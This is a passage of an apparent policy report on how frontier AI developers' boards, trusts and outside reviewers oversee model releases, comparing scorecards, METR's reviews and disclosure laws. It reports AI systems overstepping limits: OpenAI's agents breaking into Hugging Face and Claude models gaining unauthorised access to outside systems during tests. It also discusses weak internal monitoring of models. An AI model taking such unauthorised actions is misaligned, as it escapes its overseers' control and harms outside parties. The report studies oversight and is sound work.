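| "Appropriate governance function" | Not named, and possibly the same forum | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Three independent directors | Can investigate, with no stated veto |
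| Alphabet's board | Seven independent directors, the founders and the chief executive | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |

Of these, only the full board could clearly stop a release that Pichai wanted, and the founders could then replace the board. The Launch Review forum may well reject models, but Google does not explain whether Pichai could overrule it. The AGI council could match Google's description without any independent members, because Page, Brin and Pichai are also Alphabet directors. It may therefore not connect independent directors with the people who build the models, although it appears to.

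*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) is a review of that policy by a researcher at the think tank GovAI. The researcher praises the policy's stronger security and its new lower thresholds, which trigger an assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes severe. But the researcher objects that Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The policy's governance section is one paragraph long. The researcher also notes that the policy now refers to "Google" where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind".

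The standard the unnamed body applies is also flexible. When it weighs the risk that people will misuse a model, it may consider what competitors have already released. Google reasons that if similar models are available with few safeguards, one more adds little danger. That can be true of a single release, but it also means a careless competitor makes it easier for Google to approve its own model. Outsiders would need to see the decisions to know how often this happens.

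### Meta's founder and his fellow directors

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls most of the shareholder votes. According to an investor proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, he holds more than 61 percent of the votes and 14 percent of the economic interest. Unlike Page and Brin, he can replace a director without anyone else's agreement.

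Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) marks several of Meta's directors as independent, including Dana White, who runs the martial arts business Ultimate Fighting Championship, and Tony Xu, co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash. Both have run large businesses, but neither made a career in AI research. Appointing a specialist, or giving a committee charge of AI risk, would make the board better informed but would not give it more power, because Zuckerberg could vote the committee's members off the board.

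The votes at Meta's May 2026 meeting show what other shareholders wanted. Zuckerberg had about 66 percent of the votes present, based on the share counts in Meta's filing (Meta, 2026). *Meta AGM Results* gives the official support for each proposal and lists the 3.4 billion votes he controlled. The right-hand column below excludes those votes, assuming that he voted against every proposal and that everyone else present voted.

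| Proposal | Official support | Approximate support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| End the unequal voting rights | 26.5 percent | 78 percent |
| Report votes separately for each class of share | 20.1 percent | 59 percent |
| Oversight of how Meta uses data for AI | 10.2 percent | 30 percent |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6 percent | 19 percent |

If some of the other shareholders did not vote on a proposal, its true support among those who did was somewhat higher. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) had urged investors to back the second proposal, which would have made this calculation unnecessary for outsiders. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee for pay, nominations and governance, would have kept her seat with only 56.3 percent, according to *Meta AGM Results*.

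Most outside shareholders therefore wanted more say over Meta, but most also rejected the two AI proposals. Some may have thought the proposals were badly drafted or unnecessary. Even so, giving every share one vote would make Zuckerberg answerable to investors without making Meta noticeably more careful with AI.

### The Oversight Board

In 2019, Meta launched the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews what Meta removes from its social networks and what it leaves up. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts but may reject its wider recommendations. Meta funds the Board through a separate trust, so it can't take back money it has already handed over, but the Board depends on Meta for further funding.

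In July 2026, two members of Meta's Oversight Board, the law professor Kenji Yoshino and the lawyer Ronaldo Lemos, drew lessons for AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a better record than most company overseers can show, and anyone can read the decisions. But the figure combines full and partial adoption, and it does not show how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway.

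The Board cannot stop Meta from releasing an AI model, change the company's budget or remove a director. Anthropic's trust cannot decide releases either, but it can choose most of Anthropic's directors.

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies that rule on specific decisions. They would require:

- funding that the company cannot take back;
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom the company can remove only for cause;
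- standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law or its own earlier commitments;
- published decisions with reasons, and a public reply from the company to every ruling and recommendation.

They criticise Anthropic's trust for its secrecy and its trustees' one-year terms. They also write that directors appointed by the trust "now hold a board majority", although the trust had lost its majority in May, when Jay Kreps resigned. If two specialists in company oversight missed this change, ordinary readers are unlikely to keep track of who controls the board.

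Yoshino and Lemos's proposal would suit some AI decisions better than others. An outside panel could rule on whether a company had followed its own safety policy before a release, much as the Oversight Board checks Meta's decisions against Meta's rules. The panel would need access to confidential test results and would have to decide within days or weeks. Mistakes would also be more serious, because Meta can restore a post it wrongly deleted but cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Yoshino and Lemos concede that moderating content differs from governing AI, and as members of the Oversight Board they have an interest in promoting its model. The requirement to publish reasons is the easiest part to adopt, because a company's existing safety committee could do this without new powers.

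### The benefit status that xAI dropped

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", as quoted by The Decoder. Nevada requires such companies to have their impact assessed every year and to publish a report on it.

In May 2024, xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that filings with Nevada's secretary of state revealed the change. The state's online registry lists the date and type of each company filing. An early copy of xAI's page, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), shows that the company was formed on 9 March 2023. Anyone who checked the filings after May 2024 could have found the change, but a registry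 does not alert the public when a company amends its founding documents.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology checked and found that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation, CNBC reported. By then more than a year had passed since the change. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report. The lawyer seems not to have known about the change. Fortune (2025) made the same mistake that month.

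Penalties for misleading a judge deter lies but do little to stop a lawyer from repeating an outdated fact in good faith. The registry was the better source here because the filing itself changed the company's status. An earlier clue was that xAI had never published an impact report, according to the CNBC summary. Outsiders can notice a missing report without knowing where else to look.

The nonprofit accused xAI of using benefit status for publicity and then abandoning it. Losing the status probably changed little inside the company, since it gives the public no vote and no right to sue. The loss matters more as evidence about self-reported commitments, because xAI could drop its own without outside consent. OpenAI would need California's consent to end its 2025 agreement.

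### Musk's control through SpaceX

xAI took over Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX paid in shares, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). SpaceX's accounts treat both mergers as deals between companies under common control. Musk was effectively on both sides, a situation in which shareholders most need directors who are independent of the controller.

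SpaceX filed in May 2026 to list its shares. investingLive (2026) reports that Musk held 12.3 percent of the ordinary Class A shares and 93.6 percent of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. That gave him 85.1 percent of all votes before the offering.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a second protection for Musk's control, a rule that Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board. Musk could therefore lose his overall majority by issuing or selling Class A shares and still choose most of the directors, as long as he kept most of the Class B votes. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX intends to use Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies. Because it is a Texas corporation, Delaware's case law on conflicted directors does not govern it.

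Musk has a stronger position than anyone at the other developers. Anthropic's founders have 50.1 percent of general votes but cannot fill the trust's board seats, whereas Musk can fill any seat on SpaceX's board.

### The case for ordinary structures

One advantage of ordinary structures is that responsibility is clear. If Meta releases a dangerous model, Zuckerberg could have stopped it, and he cannot blame a trust or a committee. By contrast, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outsiders could not tell whether the Safety and Security Committee had failed or managers had failed to inform it. Another advantage is that founders have a lot of money at stake. Zuckerberg bears about 14 percent of any fall in Meta's value, while the self-appointed guardians that Fried and Reiter worry about may lose nothing when they make a reckless decision.

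Listed companies must also publish far more than private ones. SpaceX's prospectus included the first audited public figures on xAI's finances within the merged company. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) adds that Anthropic, a competitor, was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, which is relevant to assessing either company's board.

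Shareholders can also sue, as Boeing's did. The investors who wanted Alphabet's committee charter to cover AI cited a recent settlement between Alphabet and its shareholders.

These protections work best for people who own shares. Even then, a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore other investors, and the money from a suit like Boeing's goes to the company rather than the people harmed. Disclosure rules also reflect investors' concerns. Alphabet reports charging a company linked to Brin $8.4 million for the use of an aircraft hangar, but its safety policy does not name the people who decide whether a Gemini model is safe to release.

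Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to found a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. He told the *New York Times*, as quoted by Axios, that Discovery Loop might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Google will be one of its investors and will supply its computing power.

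## What outside scorecards measure about governance

Few people have time to compare every AI developer's charters, prospectuses and court transcripts, so the scorecards that several organisations publish can seem like a substitute. One of the broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, gave Anthropic a B for governance, the best grade of the nine companies. Readers can learn much less about Anthropic's board from that grade than they might expect.

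### How the Index produces a grade

The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports and a questionnaire. Five companies answered the questionnaire: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and current harms, and sent it to seven outside reviewers, most of them academics.

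Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and they could choose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The Institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B), averaged them to get a score for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

The governance domain has four indicators. One covers a company's structure and mandate, meaning whether its legal form, ownership and directors' duties allow it to put safety ahead of profit. The other three cover whistleblowing: how openly the company publishes its policy for staff who report wrongdoing, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. If reviewers weighed the four equally, structure would make up a quarter of the governance grade and about 4 percent of the overall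 score.

Reviewers assess who can stop a release under a different domain, on companies' safety policies. There they criticised Meta's policy for giving the board no power over releases, and OpenAI's for letting executives overrule its Safety Advisory Group. A company's governance grade may therefore not reflect whether its board can stop a release, which is one of the most important powers a board can have.

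### Grades that changed without new evidence

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, used the same four governance indicators. The table shows the grades from both editions alongside what changed in the evidence the reviewers received.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Main changes in the governance evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | Published a whistleblowing policy |
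| OpenAI | C+ | C | Revised its whistleblowing policy; dismissed an executive in disputed circumstances |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- | New disputes with former staff |
| Meta | D | D+ | Answered the questionnaire, which it had not done in December |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- | None of substance |
| xAI | D | F | SpaceX took it over; it stopped answering the questionnaire |
| DeepSeek | D | F | None |
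| Z.ai | D | F | None |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | New to the Index |

The three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, all received lower grades on practically the same evidence. Going by the cut-offs for the overall grades, a fall from D to F means a drop of more than 0.3 points, so something other than the companies' governance must have changed.

One possible explanation is that the panel changed. Two of December's eight reviewers left and one joined. Suppose four people graded governance, and the newcomer gave a company one letter grade less than a predecessor had. The average would fall by 0.25 points, nearly enough to turn a C+ into a C. Reviewers also disagreed about how to grade a lack of evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave them credit because nobody had reported retaliation there. Both views are defensible,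 since a company with no known cases may treat its staff well or may keep complaints out of the news.

A tiny change in score can also change a company's letter grade. OpenAI's overall score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, and its grade went from C+ to C, although the Institute's 2026 report gives a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) of July, the first of two editions that year, makes it possible to compare overall scores across three editions. Anthropic's score barely changed (2.64, 2.67 and 2.66), while DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked first, second and third each time. That ranking is more reliable than any single company's rise or fall over six months.

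Scores can also move when a company answers the Institute's questionnaire, as Meta's better grade shows. The Institute's staff rate each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, and Meta's average rose from 2.2 to 4.7 after it answered. Some of this may reflect new protections, since Meta said it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks. But Meta was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta's grade rose although reviewers held this against it. OpenAI's policy average rose from 4.8 to 5.4, but its governance grade fell.

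### Board changes the reviewers did not see

The 2026 evidence on Anthropic's structure is labeled "Same as AI Safety Index Summer 2025". Directors elected by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust became a majority of the board in April 2026 and lost that majority in May, both before evidence collection ended. The entry omits both events and still describes a trust majority as due within four years. Reviewers may have learned of the changes from the news, but nothing in the material they received about the board could explain the grade's rise from B- to B. The new whistleblowing policy is a more likely reason.

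The Institute carried over OpenAI's entry from December 2025. The entry covers the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation's control and the Safety and Security Committee. It does not mention that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, or include Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026 about the committee's requests for delay.

The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are each a single line classifying the company as for-profit. Neither mentions the founders' voting control at Alphabet and Meta. The xAI entry gives the price SpaceX paid for the company but not Elon Musk's share of the votes. No entry lists a company's directors or their financial ties.

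The Institute has also made at least one outright mistake about structure. Its July 2025 edition attributed to xAI a statement of purpose that came from an outside article written by Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Institute corrected this in the next edition and explained how it had happened, which is good practice. But the mistake shows how easily people researching seven companies can miss an error in a plausible sentence about a company's legal purpose.

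### A reporting line to the board

One of the 29 whistleblowing items concerns boards directly. It covers whether staff have a separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee. This is a good item for outsiders to assess because anyone with the policy can look for such a channel, and having one bears on whether a board can learn things that executives would rather hide from it.

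| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 0 |
| Meta | 5 | 0 |

The other companies scored 0 each time the Future of Life Institute assessed them. Anthropic's score probably changed because the Institute assessed a different document, not because Anthropic abolished its reporting line to the board. According to the Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic had a private policy in late 2025 and expected to share more soon. The 2026 scores rest mainly on the policy it then published. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that this policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct is covered by policies that Anthropic has not published.

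The Institute gives a 0 whenever it has no information on an item, so a 0 can mean either that the company has no such channel or that the available documents don't mention one. Recording the answer as unknown would have been fairer and would have avoided penalising Anthropic on this item after it published more.

Google's whistleblowing scores changed even though the company told the Institute that its policy had not changed since the previous year. Its score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0, its score for protecting the people who investigate reports rose from 0 to 8, and its average rose from 4.9 to 5.6. Google may have overlooked a change, but it seems more likely that the Institute's staff read similar material differently the second time. Even scores for specific items can be unstable if nobody publishes the reasoning behind them.

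OpenAI's rise may reflect a real improvement. According to an earlier web page about its *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handled reports, and certain issues "may also be shared" with the audit committee. The score of 10 is for the 12 January version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). OpenAI told the Institute that staff can now report to a board member or committee.

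A whistleblowing channel is useful only if people use it, and it is unknown whether anyone used one to warn OpenAI's directors before the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer worried about a test may have no complaint about an executive. A company could show that its channel works by publishing how many reports reached the board and what the board did about them. All nine companies scored 0 for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work.

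### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, assesses much less material in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates twelve developers on their safety policies alone, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI's researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, where 10 means the policy barely mentions the subject, 50 means it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. A policy scores higher if it says the company "will" do something than if it says the company "may consider" doing so.

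The researchers weighted each criterion, grouped the criteria into four areas and counted the areas equally. Anthropic scored 26 percent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance. Its overall average of 34 percent was the highest of the twelve.

| Company | SaferAI's governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 percent |
| G42, an Emirati developer | 38 percent |
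| OpenAI | 35 percent |
| xAI | 16 percent |
| Meta | 15 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 12 percent |
| Median of all twelve | 20 percent |

A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 75 percent for governance. Most score far lower because they describe few independent checks. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a senior executive in charge of risk, three others scored 25 percent, and the rest scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which Schuett thinks should report to the board.

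A total of this kind changes little when the board changes. If oversight by directors counted for a tenth of the governance score (an invented weight), a company whose policy went from not mentioning the board to describing its role perfectly would gain 10 points on governance and 2.5 overall. Giving the board a new veto over every release could affect the total less than clearer wording elsewhere in the policy.

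The great advantage of SaferAI's method is that readers can check and dispute its scores. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so someone who disagrees with Meta's score for audit arrangements can read the passage behind it. Nobody outside the Institute can check the Index's governance grades this way.

Its main limitation is that it covers only what companies have written. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which promised in its policy to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The researchers also score whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so a company could earn credit for promising outside audits and then hire a weak auditor. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

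Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has less to do with boards. It measures how open developers are about their models, and a company could publish a lot about a model while disclosing nothing about how its directors make decisions.

### Grading OpenAI against its own promises

Not For Private Gain reviews whether OpenAI has kept its 20 concessions to California and Delaware. *OpenAI Report Card*, from a coalition of critics, also judges the company against what it agreed to.

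This approach leaves less room for the grader's opinions than choosing between a B and a C. Whether the chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits on the company's board, for example, is a matter of fact. *OpenAI Report Card* expressed little enthusiasm for Paul Christiano's appointment but still counted that term as met.

Grading companies against their promises can't be used to rank them, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have no agreement with a regulator comparable to OpenAI's. It also favours companies that promise little. OpenAI could honour all 20 concessions and still have nearly the same people on both boards.

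### Taking companies at their word

The biggest weakness of the Index is that the Institute cannot check companies' claims. It "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. SaferAI also takes policies at face value. This is a particular problem when judging boards, because outsiders can count directors but rarely see what they do. A scorecard based on Boeing's public documents would have credited its board with safety monitoring that, according to shareholders, never happened.

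Scorecards also reward disclosure itself. One indicator in the Index's information-sharing domain is whether a company answered the Institute's own questionnaire. This gives companies a reason to answer, and the public benefits from the replies. But a company with good practices may score below one with poor practices that discloses more. SaferAI responds that companies ought to make this information public so that outsiders can hold them to account. That is a fair reason to grade disclosure, but a disclosure grade still doesn't measure how well a board works.

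The graders have their own views on AI policy. Another indicator in the Index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A well-run company could reasonably disagree with that call. One panelist, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the Future of Life Institute quotes another, David Krueger, calling the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and strong opinions formed over years of study are not such a conflict. But because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the campaigners grade more harshly than the other reviewers.

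SaferAI had a more direct interest in one result, because it had helped G42 write the policy that it then ranked second of twelve for governance. SaferAI discloses this. AIWI supported the Index's research on whistleblowing policies and says it also sent OpenAI's leadership an assessment of the company's 2024 policy. OpenAI then published a longer policy, and its score went up. AIWI does not claim credit for the revision and reports that OpenAI said it was already under way.

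The scorecards are also not fully independent of each other. For the domain on safety policies, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though the Institute's own reviewers decided the grades. If both rate a company's safety policy highly, that is weaker evidence than two independent high ratings would be.

### Whether the scorecards reveal retreat

The best defence of scorecards is that they repeat the same questions. The Institute keeps most of its indicators stable so that readers can see when a company drops a commitment. This let it report in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios reported the finding under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). SaferAI's researchers made a comparison few others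 would have made, between xAI's draft and final policies, and noticed a similar retreat: the final version left out the draft's specific danger thresholds.

This is a persuasive defence of the evidence, but the letter grades obscured the retreat from earlier promises. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change of policy had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety policy rose from C+ to B-. Meta's grade also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Improvements elsewhere in the policies may have outweighed the lost promises, but anyone who looked only at the grades would have missed the Institute's own warning.

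The same method could work for boards if the Institute recorded a few dated facts about each company in every edition: who elected each director, which directors have financial ties to the company or its suppliers, and how often the board or a committee has delayed a release. Much of this is already public. The reviewers could have seen both changes in the trust's majority from a list of Anthropic's directors and who elected them, like the one loops compiled.

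## Evidence from reviewers with inside access and from disclosure laws

People who compile scorecards work mostly from information companies choose to share. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has also read some of Anthropic's private material. Its 2026 reviews are a rare chance to compare a developer's public and internal accounts of its risks. METR assessed risk, not the board, but directors depend on the same internal reports.

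### METR and the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report. This let them judge whether Anthropic's argument held together and whether the public version represented it fairly, but they could not check the internal version against the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but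 did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes METR's agreement less reassuring, because limited capabilities will offer less protection as models improve, even if Anthropic's managers and directors do their jobs as before. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

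METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But although METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating, readers who judged the monitoring from the public evidence alone would have trusted it too much.

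Self-reports can also be unflattering. In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The lapse lasted eleven months, until April 2026. Few outsiders could have discovered this on their own.

None of this is evidence about what Anthropic's directors did. METR's review would read the same whether Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee, had read the withheld examples and demanded better monitoring or had never discussed them.

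An earlier review relied partly on public evidence. In March, after reading an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had not caught. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. There is no such record of public use for models a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic disclosed in August, so directors and reviewers depend far more on what staff tell them about those models.

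### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with its researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

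The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

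METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's public statement was defensible because the company's best estimate was below 2, but the statement left out the company's doubts. A director who read "not yet" would have less reason to ask about extra precautions than one who read that the models might already have crossed the threshold.

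Most of the public still cannot check who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Readers have gained a second opinion from people without Anthropic's commercial interest, but they have to take most of it on trust.

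Preparing for a reviewer can expose mistakes before the reviewer finds anything. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic announced three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The July error seems to have been an honest mistake, but a board relying on that announcement would also have had the wrong number of cases.

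### Promises of permanent access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's access had begun. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged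 material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are much better than those of the misalignment review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely. They are also narrower than those of METR's November assessment, under which Anthropic could redact anything not already public. But the protected categories include details of how Anthropic builds its models, so an assessment of its research speed could still be heavily redacted.

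OpenAI let a METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research test its internal monitoring for three weeks, and they found several new weaknesses, according to METR. But three weeks is far short of permanent access, and in October three dismissed OpenAI researchers were still urging the company to keep its promise.

There is no good answer yet to who should pay these reviewers. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier to refuse a developer's terms. But METR also says AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, and it could do little of its present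 work if they stopped.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. The point about revocable authority is the strongest, because no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR as a reviewer. But Gyges wrote before METR's October and November reviews, in which METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points. METR therefore seems independent enough to criticise Anthropic, though it has no power to make the company act on the criticism.

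Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal powers and can take their findings to the directors. METR's researchers have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk staff, which would not ordinarily include board minutes or private meetings with directors. Anthropic could easily close much of this gap by letting METR meet Narasimhan and Liddell several times a year without managers in the room.

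Evaluators might find a board easier to assess than a model. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. But someone with access to the relevant emails and minutes could establish whether directors received a test report before a release, how long they had to read it and who voted against the release. Nothing in METR's reviews or the announced terms of its access suggests that anyone has asked it to check this.

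### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers learn much of what they know from staff, so they need staff to speak freely. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

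The researchers gave a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

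OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals followed a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI needs rules on confidential information, and an agreement to work with METR would not entitle every employee to send it anything they liked. But a company could also enforce such rules more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrassed it. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need the terms of METR's engagement, the messages, and information on how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff outside the safety teams, none of which is public.

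Whichever account is right, an engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them apparently over contact with METR, may say less when a METR researcher asks about a failed test. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing a rule on what employees may tell an approved evaluator. If evaluators are to have permanent access, such a rule matters more than giving them laptops and office space.

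The ABC News report mentions no response from any director or from the Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers had addressed their letter to, so there is no public sign that the board investigated. This was a good opportunity to act, because Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the committee members with no seat on the company's board, could have reviewed the evidence in confidence and announced only whether the company had followed its own rules.

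### What the law makes companies disclose

Governments have begun to require some of the disclosures that companies used to make voluntarily. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act.

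| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Large developers publish a safety framework that describes it | Much the same | Developers assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, including the board or a similar body |
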